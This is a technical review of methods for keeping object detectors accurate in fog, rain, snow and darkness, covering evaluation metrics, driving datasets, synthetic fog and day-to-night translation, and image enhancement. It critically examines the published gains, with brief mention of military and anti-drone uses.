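# Adapting object detectors to bad weather and night: methods, measured gains and risks in military use

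## Why do detectors trained on clear days fail in bad weather and at night?

Object detectors find objects in an image and name them. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks that learn from photographs in which people have drawn a box round every object and given it a class. Most of those photographs show clear days, and a network trained on them loses accuracy in rain and snow, sometimes in fog, and most of all at night. Part of the loss arises because the training images looked different. Domain adaptation methods, which try to regain accuracy without new labels, may recover that part. Another part arises because a dark or foggy photograph holds less information, and training cannot restore the missing detail.

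### What a detector produces and how researchers score it

For each image, a detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes this score as the certainty that an object of that class is present at that location. The user sets a threshold, and boxes that score below it are discarded. Bad weather often causes missed detections by lowering scores below this threshold. For example, the detector might still draw a box around a half-hidden pedestrian but give it a score of 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it would get on a clear day, so the box is removed.

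The usual measure of accuracy is average precision. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out the calculation. The evaluator picks a threshold, keeps the boxes that score above it, and compares them with the true boxes. For AP50, a box is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a true box (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) is at least 0.5. Two ratios follow, where TP stands for correct boxes, FP for false ones and FN for objects that the detector missed:

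$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Under the rules of COCO, a widely used benchmark, evaluators read this curve at 101 evenly spaced values of recall, as *DART* (2024) explains. mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A stricter version averages the result over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and always gives lower numbers.

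Calibration is a separate matter. A detector is well calibrated if, among all boxes with a score near 0.8, about 80 per cent are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N boxes into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between the mean confidence and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of boxes in it:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

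A calibration error of zero is perfect. Calibration matters to anyone who has to act on a detection, because the score is often the only sign on the display that a box may be wrong.

The source domain is the conditions in the labelled training images, here a clear day, and the target domain is the conditions in which the detector must work. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) describes a lower and an upper reference point for any adaptation method. The source-only model is trained on source images alone and shows the performance without adaptation. The oracle is trained with labels from the target domain and shows the performance that adaptation might reach. The comparison is fair only if both models use the same architecture and training settings as the method being tested, which many published comparisons have not ensured.

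### What weather and darkness do to an image

Fog fades the colour of objects and reduces their contrast (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*). The effect grows with distance, so a car at ten metres may look almost normal while one at two hundred metres is indistinguishable from the fog. Rain adds streaks to the image, drops on the lens or windscreen blur parts of it, and the wet road reflects lamps. Snow hides kerbs, road markings and the outlines of parked vehicles, and falling flakes cover small objects. At night the sensor receives less light, so the image is noisier, moving objects blur, and a truck may appear only as two red lights and a dark area. Headlamps also overexpose whatever surrounds them.

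A detector trained on clear days learns to recognise a truck by certain edges, textures and colours. Bad weather and darkness weaken or remove those features in the image, so the detector's score for "truck" falls. The mix of objects can change along with their appearance. Streets at night have fewer delivery trucks, and a mountain road in snow has fewer pedestrians than a city centre in June. A change in the mix also raises or lowers average precision, even if the detector recognises each object as well as before, and a single mAP50 figure combines the two effects.

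### Four sets of road images

Most of the public evidence on adaptation comes from four driving datasets, and they differ in how well they keep these effects apart.

Cityscapes is the standard source of clear-weather training images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes recording in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn and deliberately leaving out heavy rain and snow. Annotators finely outlined the objects in 5,000 of the images, and detection researchers make boxes by drawing the tightest rectangle around each outline.

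Foggy Cityscapes consists of the Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog, which Sakaridis and colleagues computed from the distance of each point in the scene. They made five versions, with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50, and kept the original labels. *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018) notes that the source and target images are originally the same. The objects and their positions are therefore identical, so any loss of accuracy is due to appearance alone. No other benchmark here isolates appearance so cleanly, although the fog is simulated.

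For the American dataset *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers, many of them in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They labelled one frame per clip with boxes for ten classes. Day and night scenes are about equally common.

The Swiss dataset ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) contains about 1,000 images each of fog, rain, snow and darkness. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded them with a GoPro camera while driving through towns, on motorways and in the countryside, and kept only stretches where the conditions were intense. They released the labels for about half of the images and held back the rest for testing. They also paired each image with a photograph of the same place on a clear day. They note that such conditions can make entire regions of an image unreadable even to people.

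### Five clear-day detectors on Swiss roads

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, with four classes (car, bus, truck and person), and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. Three belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all boxes in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, an early transformer-based detector. All five trained for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate. The middle columns of the table show the percentage by which mAP50 fell relative to its value on a test set of 3,563 clear-day BDD100K images.

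| Detector | mAP50, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 | 0.438 | 0.579 |

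Night is the worst condition for every detector, and fog appears harmless. At night, average precision fell by 22 to 34 per cent for cars and 35 to 49 per cent for people, but by 77 to 88 per cent for buses and 73 to 91 per cent for trucks. The number of training examples fits these differences better than object size does: the detectors trained on 139,549 cars and 16,784 people, but only 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses. Mahin and colleagues attribute the stability of cars to their size and distinct structure, but that cannot be the whole explanation because buses and trucks are larger.

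The headline figure for night needs caution because it depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. The 487 night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. At the paper's operating point, each of the three YOLO models detected 5 of the 22 trucks, DETR detected 8 and Faster R-CNN 9. Five out of 22 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 10 and 43 per cent. Yet mAP50 gives trucks the same weight as cars. For YOLO11m, nearly three quarters of the fall in mAP50 at night comes from buses and trucks, which make up 79 of the 2,908 labelled objects. Averaged over cars and people alone, its mAP50 falls by 27 per cent at night instead of 54, and the falls for the five detectors range from 27 to 39 per cent.

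The scarcity of trucks at night also distorts the score by lowering precision. The clear-day test set has about 0.62 trucks per image and the night set 0.045, some fourteen times fewer. If darkness had no effect on YOLO11m, so that it detected the same share of trucks and drew the same number of false truck boxes per image, its precision for trucks would still fall from 67 per cent to about 13, because far fewer of its truck boxes would contain real trucks. The measured night-time precision is also 13 per cent. The match is partly luck, since the share of trucks detected and the number of false boxes both fell at night, but it shows how closely the effect of a change in the mix of objects can resemble that of a detector failing in the dark.

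Differences in location and camera also make the effect of weather harder to isolate. The training images and clear-day test images come from American dashboard cameras, while every bad-weather image comes from ACDC, a Swiss project that used a different camera. Scores for buses fell by 51 to 68 per cent in rain. With 200 buses in the sample, this is unlikely to be chance, but Swiss buses look different from American ones, so some of the loss might have appeared in clear weather too. Other differences may make the bad-weather images easier. ACDC images contain about four cars each, against eleven in the BDD100K test set, and thinner traffic is probably easier for detectors. That may be one reason why fog appears to do so little harm. The other is that averaging hides differences between classes. For YOLO11m, the score for people fell by 10 per cent in fog, while the scores for buses and trucks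 rose, though the bus score is based on only 23 buses. A clear-day test on the same Swiss roads would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but the original release of ACDC has only 1,000, of which 500 have public labels, so it is unclear what the rain column measures. DETR scores only 0.28 on clear days, less than half the score of the larger YOLO models. Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *FogTTA* that the original DETR learns slowly, and a newer transformer detector they trained on Cityscapes scored 56.1 per cent on Foggy Cityscapes without adaptation. DETR had probably not finished learning, so its weak result is little evidence of how transformers in general perform in bad weather.

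A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide unreliable confidence scores. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the confidence of YOLO detectors stays reliable in bad weather because their ECE never exceeds 0.03, but the ECE is lower at night than by day even though accuracy halves. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains how this can happen. The ECE leaves out missed objects because they have no confidence score. Detectors also typically emit a great many boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong and therefore "well calibrated", and these dominate the average. For example, if 9,500 of 10,000 boxes have a score of 0.01 and are all wrong, while the other 500 have a score of 0.8 and only half are right, the ECE is about 0.025. That is in the range of the YOLO models, although the boxes an operator would look at are far less reliable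 than their scores imply. Some researchers have proposed counting each missed object as a false box with full confidence, which would include misses in the ECE. Faster R-CNN and DETR have larger calibration errors that grow in all four conditions, which is a clearer sign of unreliable confidence.

### How much of the loss adaptation could recover

Training on the right images may recover only part of the accuracy a detector loses outside daytime. The best public check on this comes from Yu and colleagues, who stayed within BDD100K and so held country and type of footage roughly constant. They trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images and measured an average precision, on COCO's scoring, of 30.6 by day and 23.6 outside daytime, a category that includes dawn and dusk. That is a relative loss of 23 per cent, much closer to the figure for cars and people above than to the headline figure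 of 50 to 63 per cent. The same detector trained on 30,000 images from outside daytime scored 25.3 on such images, recovering only 1.7 of the seven points lost. Training on a random mixture of day and night images recovered 2.4. The rest of the loss seems to come from the night images themselves or the objects in them.

In synthetic fog, the room for improvement is also modest. Abedi and colleagues report 56.1 for their source-only model and 60.8 for the oracle, so an adaptation method that matched the oracle would gain 4.7 points. The gap appears wider in semantic segmentation, where networks assign a class to every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues found that segmentation models trained on clear-weather Cityscapes deteriorated severely on ACDC, and that labelled bad-weather images were indispensable for good performance. But there too, the country changed along with the weather. It seems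 safest to assume that how much adaptation can recover varies a great deal between conditions and tasks, and to compare any reported gain with an oracle.

### Which data are available, and when

Abedi and colleagues distinguish three settings for adaptation by the data each requires. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer trains the detector on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, before it goes into use. In source-free adaptation, the developer no longer has the source images, perhaps for reasons of privacy or storage, and adapts a trained detector offline using a collection of unlabelled target images. In test-time adaptation, the detector updates itself during use on a stream of unlabelled images. It often sees each image only once and must keep producing detections while it adapts.

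Adapting detectors has a clear appeal for armed forces, although the public evidence for it is civilian. Labelled images of bad weather are scarce even for ordinary traffic. ACDC's annotators needed an average of 3.3 hours per image, though they drew outlines accurate to the pixel, which take much longer than boxes. BDD100K relied on tens of thousands of volunteer drivers. Armed forces have no comparable group to photograph another country's armoured vehicles at night in a snowstorm. Any images they do have may be secret, which would often prevent them from giving the original training data to whoever maintains the detector in the field.

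Conditions also change within a single operation. A drone may take off at dusk and return in darkness, or cross from a clear ridge into a foggy valley. Unsupervised and source-free adaptation both need images of those conditions collected beforehand, so someone must know in advance which conditions to expect. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained detector and enough onboard computing power to keep training it.

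## Can clear-day training images be turned into fog and night images?

Labelled photographs of clear days are plentiful, so the most direct way to get labelled fog or night images is to make them from clear-day ones. A developer alters each clear image until it looks foggy or dark, keeps the boxes that annotators drew on the original, and trains an ordinary detector on the result. For fog, developers rely mainly on a simple physical formula. Night is harder because no formula gives the position and colour of every lamp, so developers train a second neural network to convert the images. Training on rendered fog has modestly improved detection in real fog. Training on converted night images has helped in some tests but lowered accuracy in others, largely because the conversion can erase or add objects while the boxes stay the same.

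### Rendering fog from distance

Fog scatters away part of the light that travels from an object to the camera. It also scatters daylight into the camera, which adds a pale veil known as airlight. Sakaridis and colleagues made Foggy Cityscapes with the standard formula for both effects:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here, I is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image, R is its brightness in clear weather, L is the airlight, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. This share depends on the distance d, in metres, and the fog's thickness β, per metre. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or about 3/β.

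When β is 0.02 per metre, visibility is 150 metres. For a dark truck 100 metres away, t = e⁻², or about 0.14. If the truck has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the road behind it 0.5 and the airlight 0.8, then in the foggy image the truck is 0.72 and the road 0.76. The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.04. At ten metres, the difference would still be 0.25.

The formula needs the distance from the camera at every pixel. Cityscapes has pairs of images from two cameras side by side, which give distance estimates with many gaps and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues filled the gaps by dividing each image into small patches of similar colour and fitting a flat surface to each. They estimated the airlight from the image itself. The formula changes only the colour and brightness of pixels, so every object stays in place and the original boxes still fit.

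### Where rendered fog departs from real fog

The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the airlight is the same across the image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night each street lamp and headlamp lights up the fog around it. Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky and strong sunlight, so their foggy versions show sharp shadows that real fog would have softened. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected a refined set with overcast skies and a plausible airlight, keeping only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images.

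Foggy Cityscapes is also easier than a real change of weather because its target images are the source scenes with fog rendered on them. An unsupervised method that trains on both sets therefore has a labelled clear version of each unlabelled foggy image. A gain on this benchmark measures how well a method copes with fading that increases smoothly with distance, but real fog can bring other changes, such as lit headlamps and wetter roads. Kay and colleagues criticise adaptation research for relying heavily on such synthetic shifts.

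Sakaridis and colleagues took Fast R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, trained on Cityscapes, trained it further on the 550 refined images, and tested it on 33 real foggy photographs. Training with light rendered fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, but the score for people stayed at 10.3. The mean over all eight classes rose only from 11.1 to 11.7. With so few test images, the scores for the rarer classes are weak evidence.

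In the same project, segmentation networks trained on lighter rendered fog (β of 0.005 or 0.01) did better on real fog than one trained on thicker fog (β of 0.02), probably because most of the real photographs showed light or medium fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained with varied fog densities matched those trained with a single density while using only three quarters as many images.

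The 2026 study also compared synthetic with real fog as training material and found that synthetic fog alone did not close the gap. Detectors trained first on synthetic fog and then on real fog gained up to 0.0117 mAP over detectors trained only on real fog, or a little over one point on a scale of 100. This gain required a learning rate ten times the default in the second stage. Synthetic fog can help more when no labelled images of real fog are available. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy scenes to improve segmentation of real foggy scenes around Zurich, and combining them with earlier synthetic data improved results further.

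### Fog-aware training for spotting drones

The largest gain comes from a study in which both the training fog and the test fog were synthetic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used Anti-UAV300, a set of videos of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, repeated each training three times, and tested both at ten fog levels. The table gives each detector's mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The last column follows from the study's fog formula for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

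| Fog level (β) | Clear-trained | Fog-aware | Light reaching the camera (t) at the image centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 11% |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 4.7% |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 1.9% |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 | 0.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.2% |

The gain was largest at β = 0.09, where fog-aware training added 0.320 and raised the share of drones found from 19 per cent with clear-day training to 76 per cent. In clear sky, fog-aware training led to a loss of 0.052, or 9.1 per cent. The clear-sky loss was only 0.018 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, so much of it came from less exact boxes. False alarms matter more to an air-defence crew than inexact boxes, and they rose from about 3 to 5 per cent of all detections in clear sky.

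The videos have no distance data, so Levy Birkental and colleagues calculated a substitute from each pixel's position, which means these β values are not per metre. Their fog vanishes at the corners of the image and is thickest at the centre, where drones mostly appear because the camera operators tracked them. When the team spread the fog evenly, the clear-trained detector scored 0.114 at the heaviest level instead of 0.022. Scores fell in a similar pattern with both fog layouts as the fog thickened, so the team argues that fog density is the main cause of the decline. That seems right, but the scores at any given level depend heavily on where the fog lies.

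The gain would probably be smaller in real fog, because a real camera adds its noise after the fog has dimmed the scene. At β = 0.09, a drone at the centre of the frame is effectively 1.3 times as far away as the visibility limit, and the full range from black to white shrinks to about five of the image's 256 grey levels. The fog-aware detector still does well, but rendering dims the camera's noise together with the scene, which leaves those few levels unusually clean. At β = 0.14, the range shrinks to about half a grey level, so rounding can erase a drone at the centre, and training could not recover it.

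### Learning to turn day into night

At night, street lamps and shop windows light some stretches of pavement and leave others dark, which uniformly darkening a day image cannot reproduce. The day image does not show which lamps would be on, so an image-translation model has to learn from real night images how scenes are usually lit and fill in the missing lighting.

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2017, learns this from two unpaired collections, such as 10,000 day images and 10,000 night images of different streets. It trains two generators: G turns day into night, and F turns night into day. Each has an opposing network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. For a day image x and a night image y, the adversarial loss for G and its discriminator D is

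$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(G(x)))]$$

Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it, so the generated images come to resemble real night images. But G could satisfy D by producing a convincing night picture of some other street. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this by requiring that an image survive the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

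The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The full objective is the sum of both adversarial losses and a weighted cycle loss. After training, the developer runs every labelled day image through G and copies that image's boxes to the output. In Kay and colleagues' framework, the translated image replaces the original in the detector's usual supervised loss.

Newer translators use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Starting from a photograph instead of pure noise can preserve much of the scene's layout. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) adapts SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. The adapted model compresses a day photograph, changes the compressed form in a single denoising step, and expands it again. Extra connections carry fine detail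 around the denoising step.

An adversarial loss trains the translator to produce images that resemble real night images. To preserve the content of the scene, another loss compares patches of the day and night versions using DINOv2, a network that has learned general visual features without labels. George and colleagues also run a fixed pedestrian detector on the translated image and penalise the translator if the detector no longer finds people in the original boxes. A final term discourages the translator from changing images that already show night.

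### When the label stays but the object does not

Cycle consistency does little to preserve small objects. A distant pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels covers about 0.01 per cent of an image of 1,920 by 1,024 pixels, so erasing it barely changes the loss. George and colleagues note that such objects may be distorted, moved or removed. If a pedestrian is removed, its bounding box remains in the training data, and the detector learns to report a person where there is only dark pavement.

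Translators can also harm training by inventing objects. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, found that translators add false tail lights and traffic signals to the background. They trace this to the discriminator. Because real night images are full of lights, adding lights is an easy way to make an image pass as night. The false lights have no bounding boxes, so training treats them as background, and the detector may learn to ignore real lights that look the same.

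The paper's own method converts the image to night in several steps. At each step, the network predicts the finished night image and moves the current image part of the way towards it, adding some noise. A segmentation network marks pixels outside the labelled boxes that resemble a traffic light, car or other labelled class. Training then pushes the features of those pixels away from the average night-time features of real objects in those classes.

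Li and colleagues compared their own translator with ten earlier ones on BDD100K. For each, they trained Faster R-CNN on real day images plus translated night images and tested it on 3,929 real night images. The scores are average precision in per cent, averaged over the stricter range of overlaps.

| Training images | All classes | Cars | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 13.75 | 25.21 | 8.28 |
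| Day + InstructPix2Pix | 10.84 | 21.76 | 3.45 |
| Day + CycleGAN | 13.16 | 26.08 | 4.60 |
| Day + MGUIT | 15.08 | 27.48 | 6.18 |
| Day + Li and colleagues' method | 17.40 | 30.01 | 8.55 |
| Real night only | 17.86 | 32.59 | 11.93 |

Five of the ten earlier translators made the detector worse overall than training on day images alone, and all ten lowered the score for traffic lights. MGUIT, which stores typical appearances for each class, did best, closing about a third of the gap between training on day images alone and training on real night images. The new method closed nearly nine tenths of the gap, but it uses box labels from the night images. A developer who has those labels could train the detector on them directly and score slightly higher. The detector trained on real night images had fewer training images than the others and no day images, so one trained on real day and night images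 would have been a stronger reference.

### A pedestrian test against real night images

George and colleagues tested their translator on EuroCity Persons, a set of street scenes from 31 European cities. Their measure, the log-average miss rate, averages the share of pedestrians missed over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Pedestron, a two-stage pedestrian detector, had a miss rate of 14 per cent by day and 20 per cent at night. Further training on 4,266 translated images reduced the night rate to 16 per cent, while training on 4,000 real night images reduced it to 14 per cent. A YOLO detector improved less, from 19 to 18 per cent with translated images and to 16 per cent with real ones.

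Two other diffusion translators did worse than no adaptation. Pedestron's miss rate rose to 21 per cent with CycleGAN-Turbo and to 37 per cent with InstructPix2Pix. The comparison favours the new method, since George and colleagues trained their own translator on EuroCity scenes and used the other two without retraining them. InstructPix2Pix also shrank each image to less than a third of its width, which would blur distant pedestrians even if the translation were perfect.

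The gain may also come partly from new scenes rather than darkness. The translated photographs came from the daytime validation set, so they gave the detectors thousands of labelled street scenes that were not in the daytime training set. Further training on the same photographs without translation would have shown how much the extra scenes contribute. Translated images plus about 850 real night images brought Pedestron down to 14 per cent, level with the full real set. However, George and colleagues do not report a detector trained on the 850 real images alone, so it is unknown how much the translated images contributed to that result.

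## Does brightening or dehazing an image before detection help?

Image enhancement brightens or dehazes each camera image before the detector processes it. This can help a detector that can't be retrained, particularly in heavy fog or very dark scenes, but it can lower accuracy on images that were only slightly degraded. Most of the benefit disappears if the developer trains the detector on dark or foggy images.

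### Three designs

The simplest design puts a fixed enhancer in front of the detector. Morawski, He and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Content and Context Cues for Low-Light Image Enhancement*, argue for it because one enhancer can serve many models, while retraining each model takes labelled dark images, which are scarce. In a joint design, the detector's errors also adjust the enhancer during training, so the enhancer learns to produce images that suit the detector, whether or not they look good to people. Other researchers skip enhancement and train the network to compute features that hardly change with the light.

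How to interpret a reported gain depends on whether the detector was retrained. If it wasn't, the gain comes from the enhancer alone, although some enhancers train on labelled dark images. If the detector was retrained on enhanced images, it has learned from labelled dark scenes, and the fair comparison is with the same detector trained on the same scenes without enhancement. That baseline is already an oracle, meaning a detector trained on labelled images from the target conditions.

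### How Zero-DCE brightens a dark pixel

Zero-DCE, which Guo and colleagues published in 2020, is a small network that predicts a brightening curve for every pixel and applies it several times. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pass computes

$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \alpha_n\, I_{n-1}\,(1 - I_{n-1})$$

The network outputs an α between −1 and 1 for each pixel, colour channel and pass. The added term is zero at brightness 0 and 1, so black stays black, white stays white and all values stay between 0 and 1. With α = 1 throughout, a pixel with a brightness of 0.05 rises to 0.10, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.56 over four passes. A pixel that starts at 0.80 would reach 0.96 after one pass and be almost pure white after two, so the network has to output a lower or negative α around street lamps and headlights.

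Zero-DCE trains without well-lit reference images. Its losses push the average brightness of each small patch towards 0.6, preserve differences between neighbouring regions, keep the three colour channels in balance and make α vary smoothly across the image, all without using information about objects.

### Why a brighter image need not suit a detector

Suppose a truck has a brightness of 0.06, the road behind it 0.05, and sensor noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.01. After the four passes above, the truck is at 0.63 and the road at 0.56, a gap about seven times as wide. But road pixels now vary between 0.48 and 0.63 because of the noise. The curve stretches the noise as much as the contrast, so the truck is easier for a person to see on a screen but stands out from the noise no better than before.

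Images taken on clear days rarely contain such coarse noise, so for a detector trained on them, enhancement may replace one unfamiliar kind of image with another. Morawski and colleagues tried to train an enhancer to avoid this noise. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to learn the difference between dark images smoothed by averaging blocks of pixels and dark images with the noise left in, then penalised the enhancer when its output resembled the noisy ones. On ExDark, a set of 7,363 real photographs taken in conditions from low light to twilight, this raised an unchanged detector's score from 34.0 with plain Zero-DCE to 37.7, still below the 40.3 it scored without any enhancement.

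Image-quality scores are a poor guide to detection. Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*, rated 12 enhancers on ExDark with BRISQUE, an automatic measure of how natural an image looks. KinD rated best and SNR worst. Yet YOLOv7, retrained on each enhancer's output, scored slightly lower with KinD (72.5) than with SNR (73.0). On the original dark images it scored higher than with either (76.1).

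### Enhancers in front of an unchanged detector

Morawski and colleagues ran images through several enhancers before passing them to an unmodified YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text. The table gives average precision over the stricter range of overlaps. SCI is a much smaller enhancer than Zero-DCE. The last column shows the team's own method, which adds the noise penalty and some guidance from object labels.

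| Test set | No enhancement | Zero-DCE | SCI | Morawski and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | 40.3 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| NOD | 42.1 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| LOD | 37.8 | 41.1 | 45.6 | 47.1 |

All three enhancers improved detection on LOD but none did on ExDark, although the team had trained them partly on ExDark images and not on LOD. LOD pairs its dark images with well-lit counterparts, on which the detector scored 59.4. Darkness lowered the score by 21.6 points, and the best enhancer recovered 43 per cent of that loss. ExDark has no such counterparts. Its scenes extend to twilight, so the detector could probably already recognise the objects in many of them. An enhancer would then have little to improve and would add some noise.

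### What remains after retraining

Wu and colleagues tested classifiers with and without retraining, which separates the effect of enhancement from that of retraining. They darkened the photographs of Caltech-256, a standard classification set. VGG, an older classifier trained on the original photographs, fell from 84.8 per cent accuracy to 74.2 on the dark copies. The best of the 12 enhancers raised its accuracy to 81.0 without retraining. Training VGG on the dark copies, without any enhancer, gave 81.3, and retraining it on enhanced copies never did better. The other three classifiers also did better after training on dark images than with the best enhancer and no retraining. The test favoured the enhancers, because the team darkened the images with a smooth curve and added no noise, so another curve could nearly reverse the darkening.

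To test detection, Wu and colleagues ran each enhancer on ExDark and retrained three detectors on its output. The table shows mAP in per cent for the original images and some of the enhancers.

| Training and test images | RetinaNet | EfficientDet | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dark images | 61.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Zero-DCE | 62.3 | 60.2 | 73.4 |
| SCI | 62.8 | 60.8 | 75.9 |
| PairLIE | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.4 |
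| RetinexNet | 60.2 | 56.7 | 70.2 |

YOLOv7, the strongest detector, did worse with all 12 enhancers. EfficientDet improved with only one, by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. RetinaNet improved with seven, by at most 1.7 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that enhancement does not notably help either task and may harm it. Their figures support this for retrained models, but classifiers that were not retrained often gained several points.

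### Training the enhancer and the detector together

More recent results appear better. *AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ExDark using YOLOv3, which scored 76.5 mAP50 when trained on the original dark images. Four fixed enhancers changed this score by −0.8 to +0.6 points. The team retrained the detector on enhanced images for SCI, one of the four, and apparently for the other three. Training SCI jointly with the detector gained 0.9 points, and two joint methods from 2025, LightStar-YOLO and FCMA-Det, gained 2.1 and 3.1. The paper's own method reached 82.1, a gain of 5.6.

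AMIEOD has three enhancers: a frozen copy of SCI, a second copy that trains with the detector, and a small network that sets the strength of ordinary filters, such as contrast and white balance, for each image. During training, the detector processes the original image I₀ and the three enhanced versions I₁ to I₃. Whichever version gives the lowest detection loss becomes the target, and training pulls the enhancers' other outputs towards it:

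$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{target} + \frac{0.2}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\mathcal{L}_{det}(I_k)$$

L_target measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the versions and the target, and L_det is the usual detection loss against the true boxes. Huang and colleagues then freeze the enhancers and the detector and train a separate network, the router, to choose one of the four versions for each new image.

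Their ablation suggests that brightening contributes almost nothing after training. With every enhancer switched off, the trained detector scored 81.9 on the original dark images, keeping 5.4 of the 5.6 points gained. Always using the frozen copy of SCI lowered the score to 79.9. The enhancers seem to act mainly as data augmentation, giving the detector more varied images to train on. The ablation has no baseline trained on as many versions of each image made with simple random changes in brightness and contrast, so it does not show whether the enhancers are needed. The gain is also smaller with newer detectors, at 0.5 points for YOLOv7 and 1.5 for a small model from the YOLOv9 family.

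### Features that do not depend on the light

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, start from a simple model of a matte surface, in which each colour value is the product of three factors: the angle of the light, the strength of the light in that colour, and the surface's own reflectance. The angle affects all colours of a pixel equally, and neighbouring pixels usually receive nearly the same light. For two neighbouring pixels with red values R₁ and R₂ and blue values B₁ and B₂, both lighting factors cancel in the ratio

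$$M = \frac{R_1 B_2}{R_2 B_1}$$

If the red values are 0.4 and 0.3 and the blue values are 0.2 and 0.3, M is 2. In a tenth of the light, every value shrinks tenfold and M is still 2. But B₁ is then only 0.02, so noise of up to 0.01 either way could put M anywhere between 1.3 and 4. M is also unreliable at the edge of a headlamp beam, where the assumption of equal light fails.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into sums and differences, which a convolution layer can compute. The team's method, YOLA, learns the filters for this layer and forces the weights in each filter to average zero, so that a uniform change of light cancels out. It then merges the results with the original image and passes the combination to the detector.

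All the detectors in this comparison were trained on ExDark's labelled images. YOLA raised the TOOD detector from 72.5 to 75.2 mAP50, but TOOD still reached 74.7 when the same layer was used without the zero-average rule. Most of the gain appears to come from the extra trainable filters, and only half a point from forcing them to ignore uniform changes of light. YOLA did not harm performance on well-lit images. When trained and tested on COCO, TOOD rose from 41.7 to 42.3 with YOLA.

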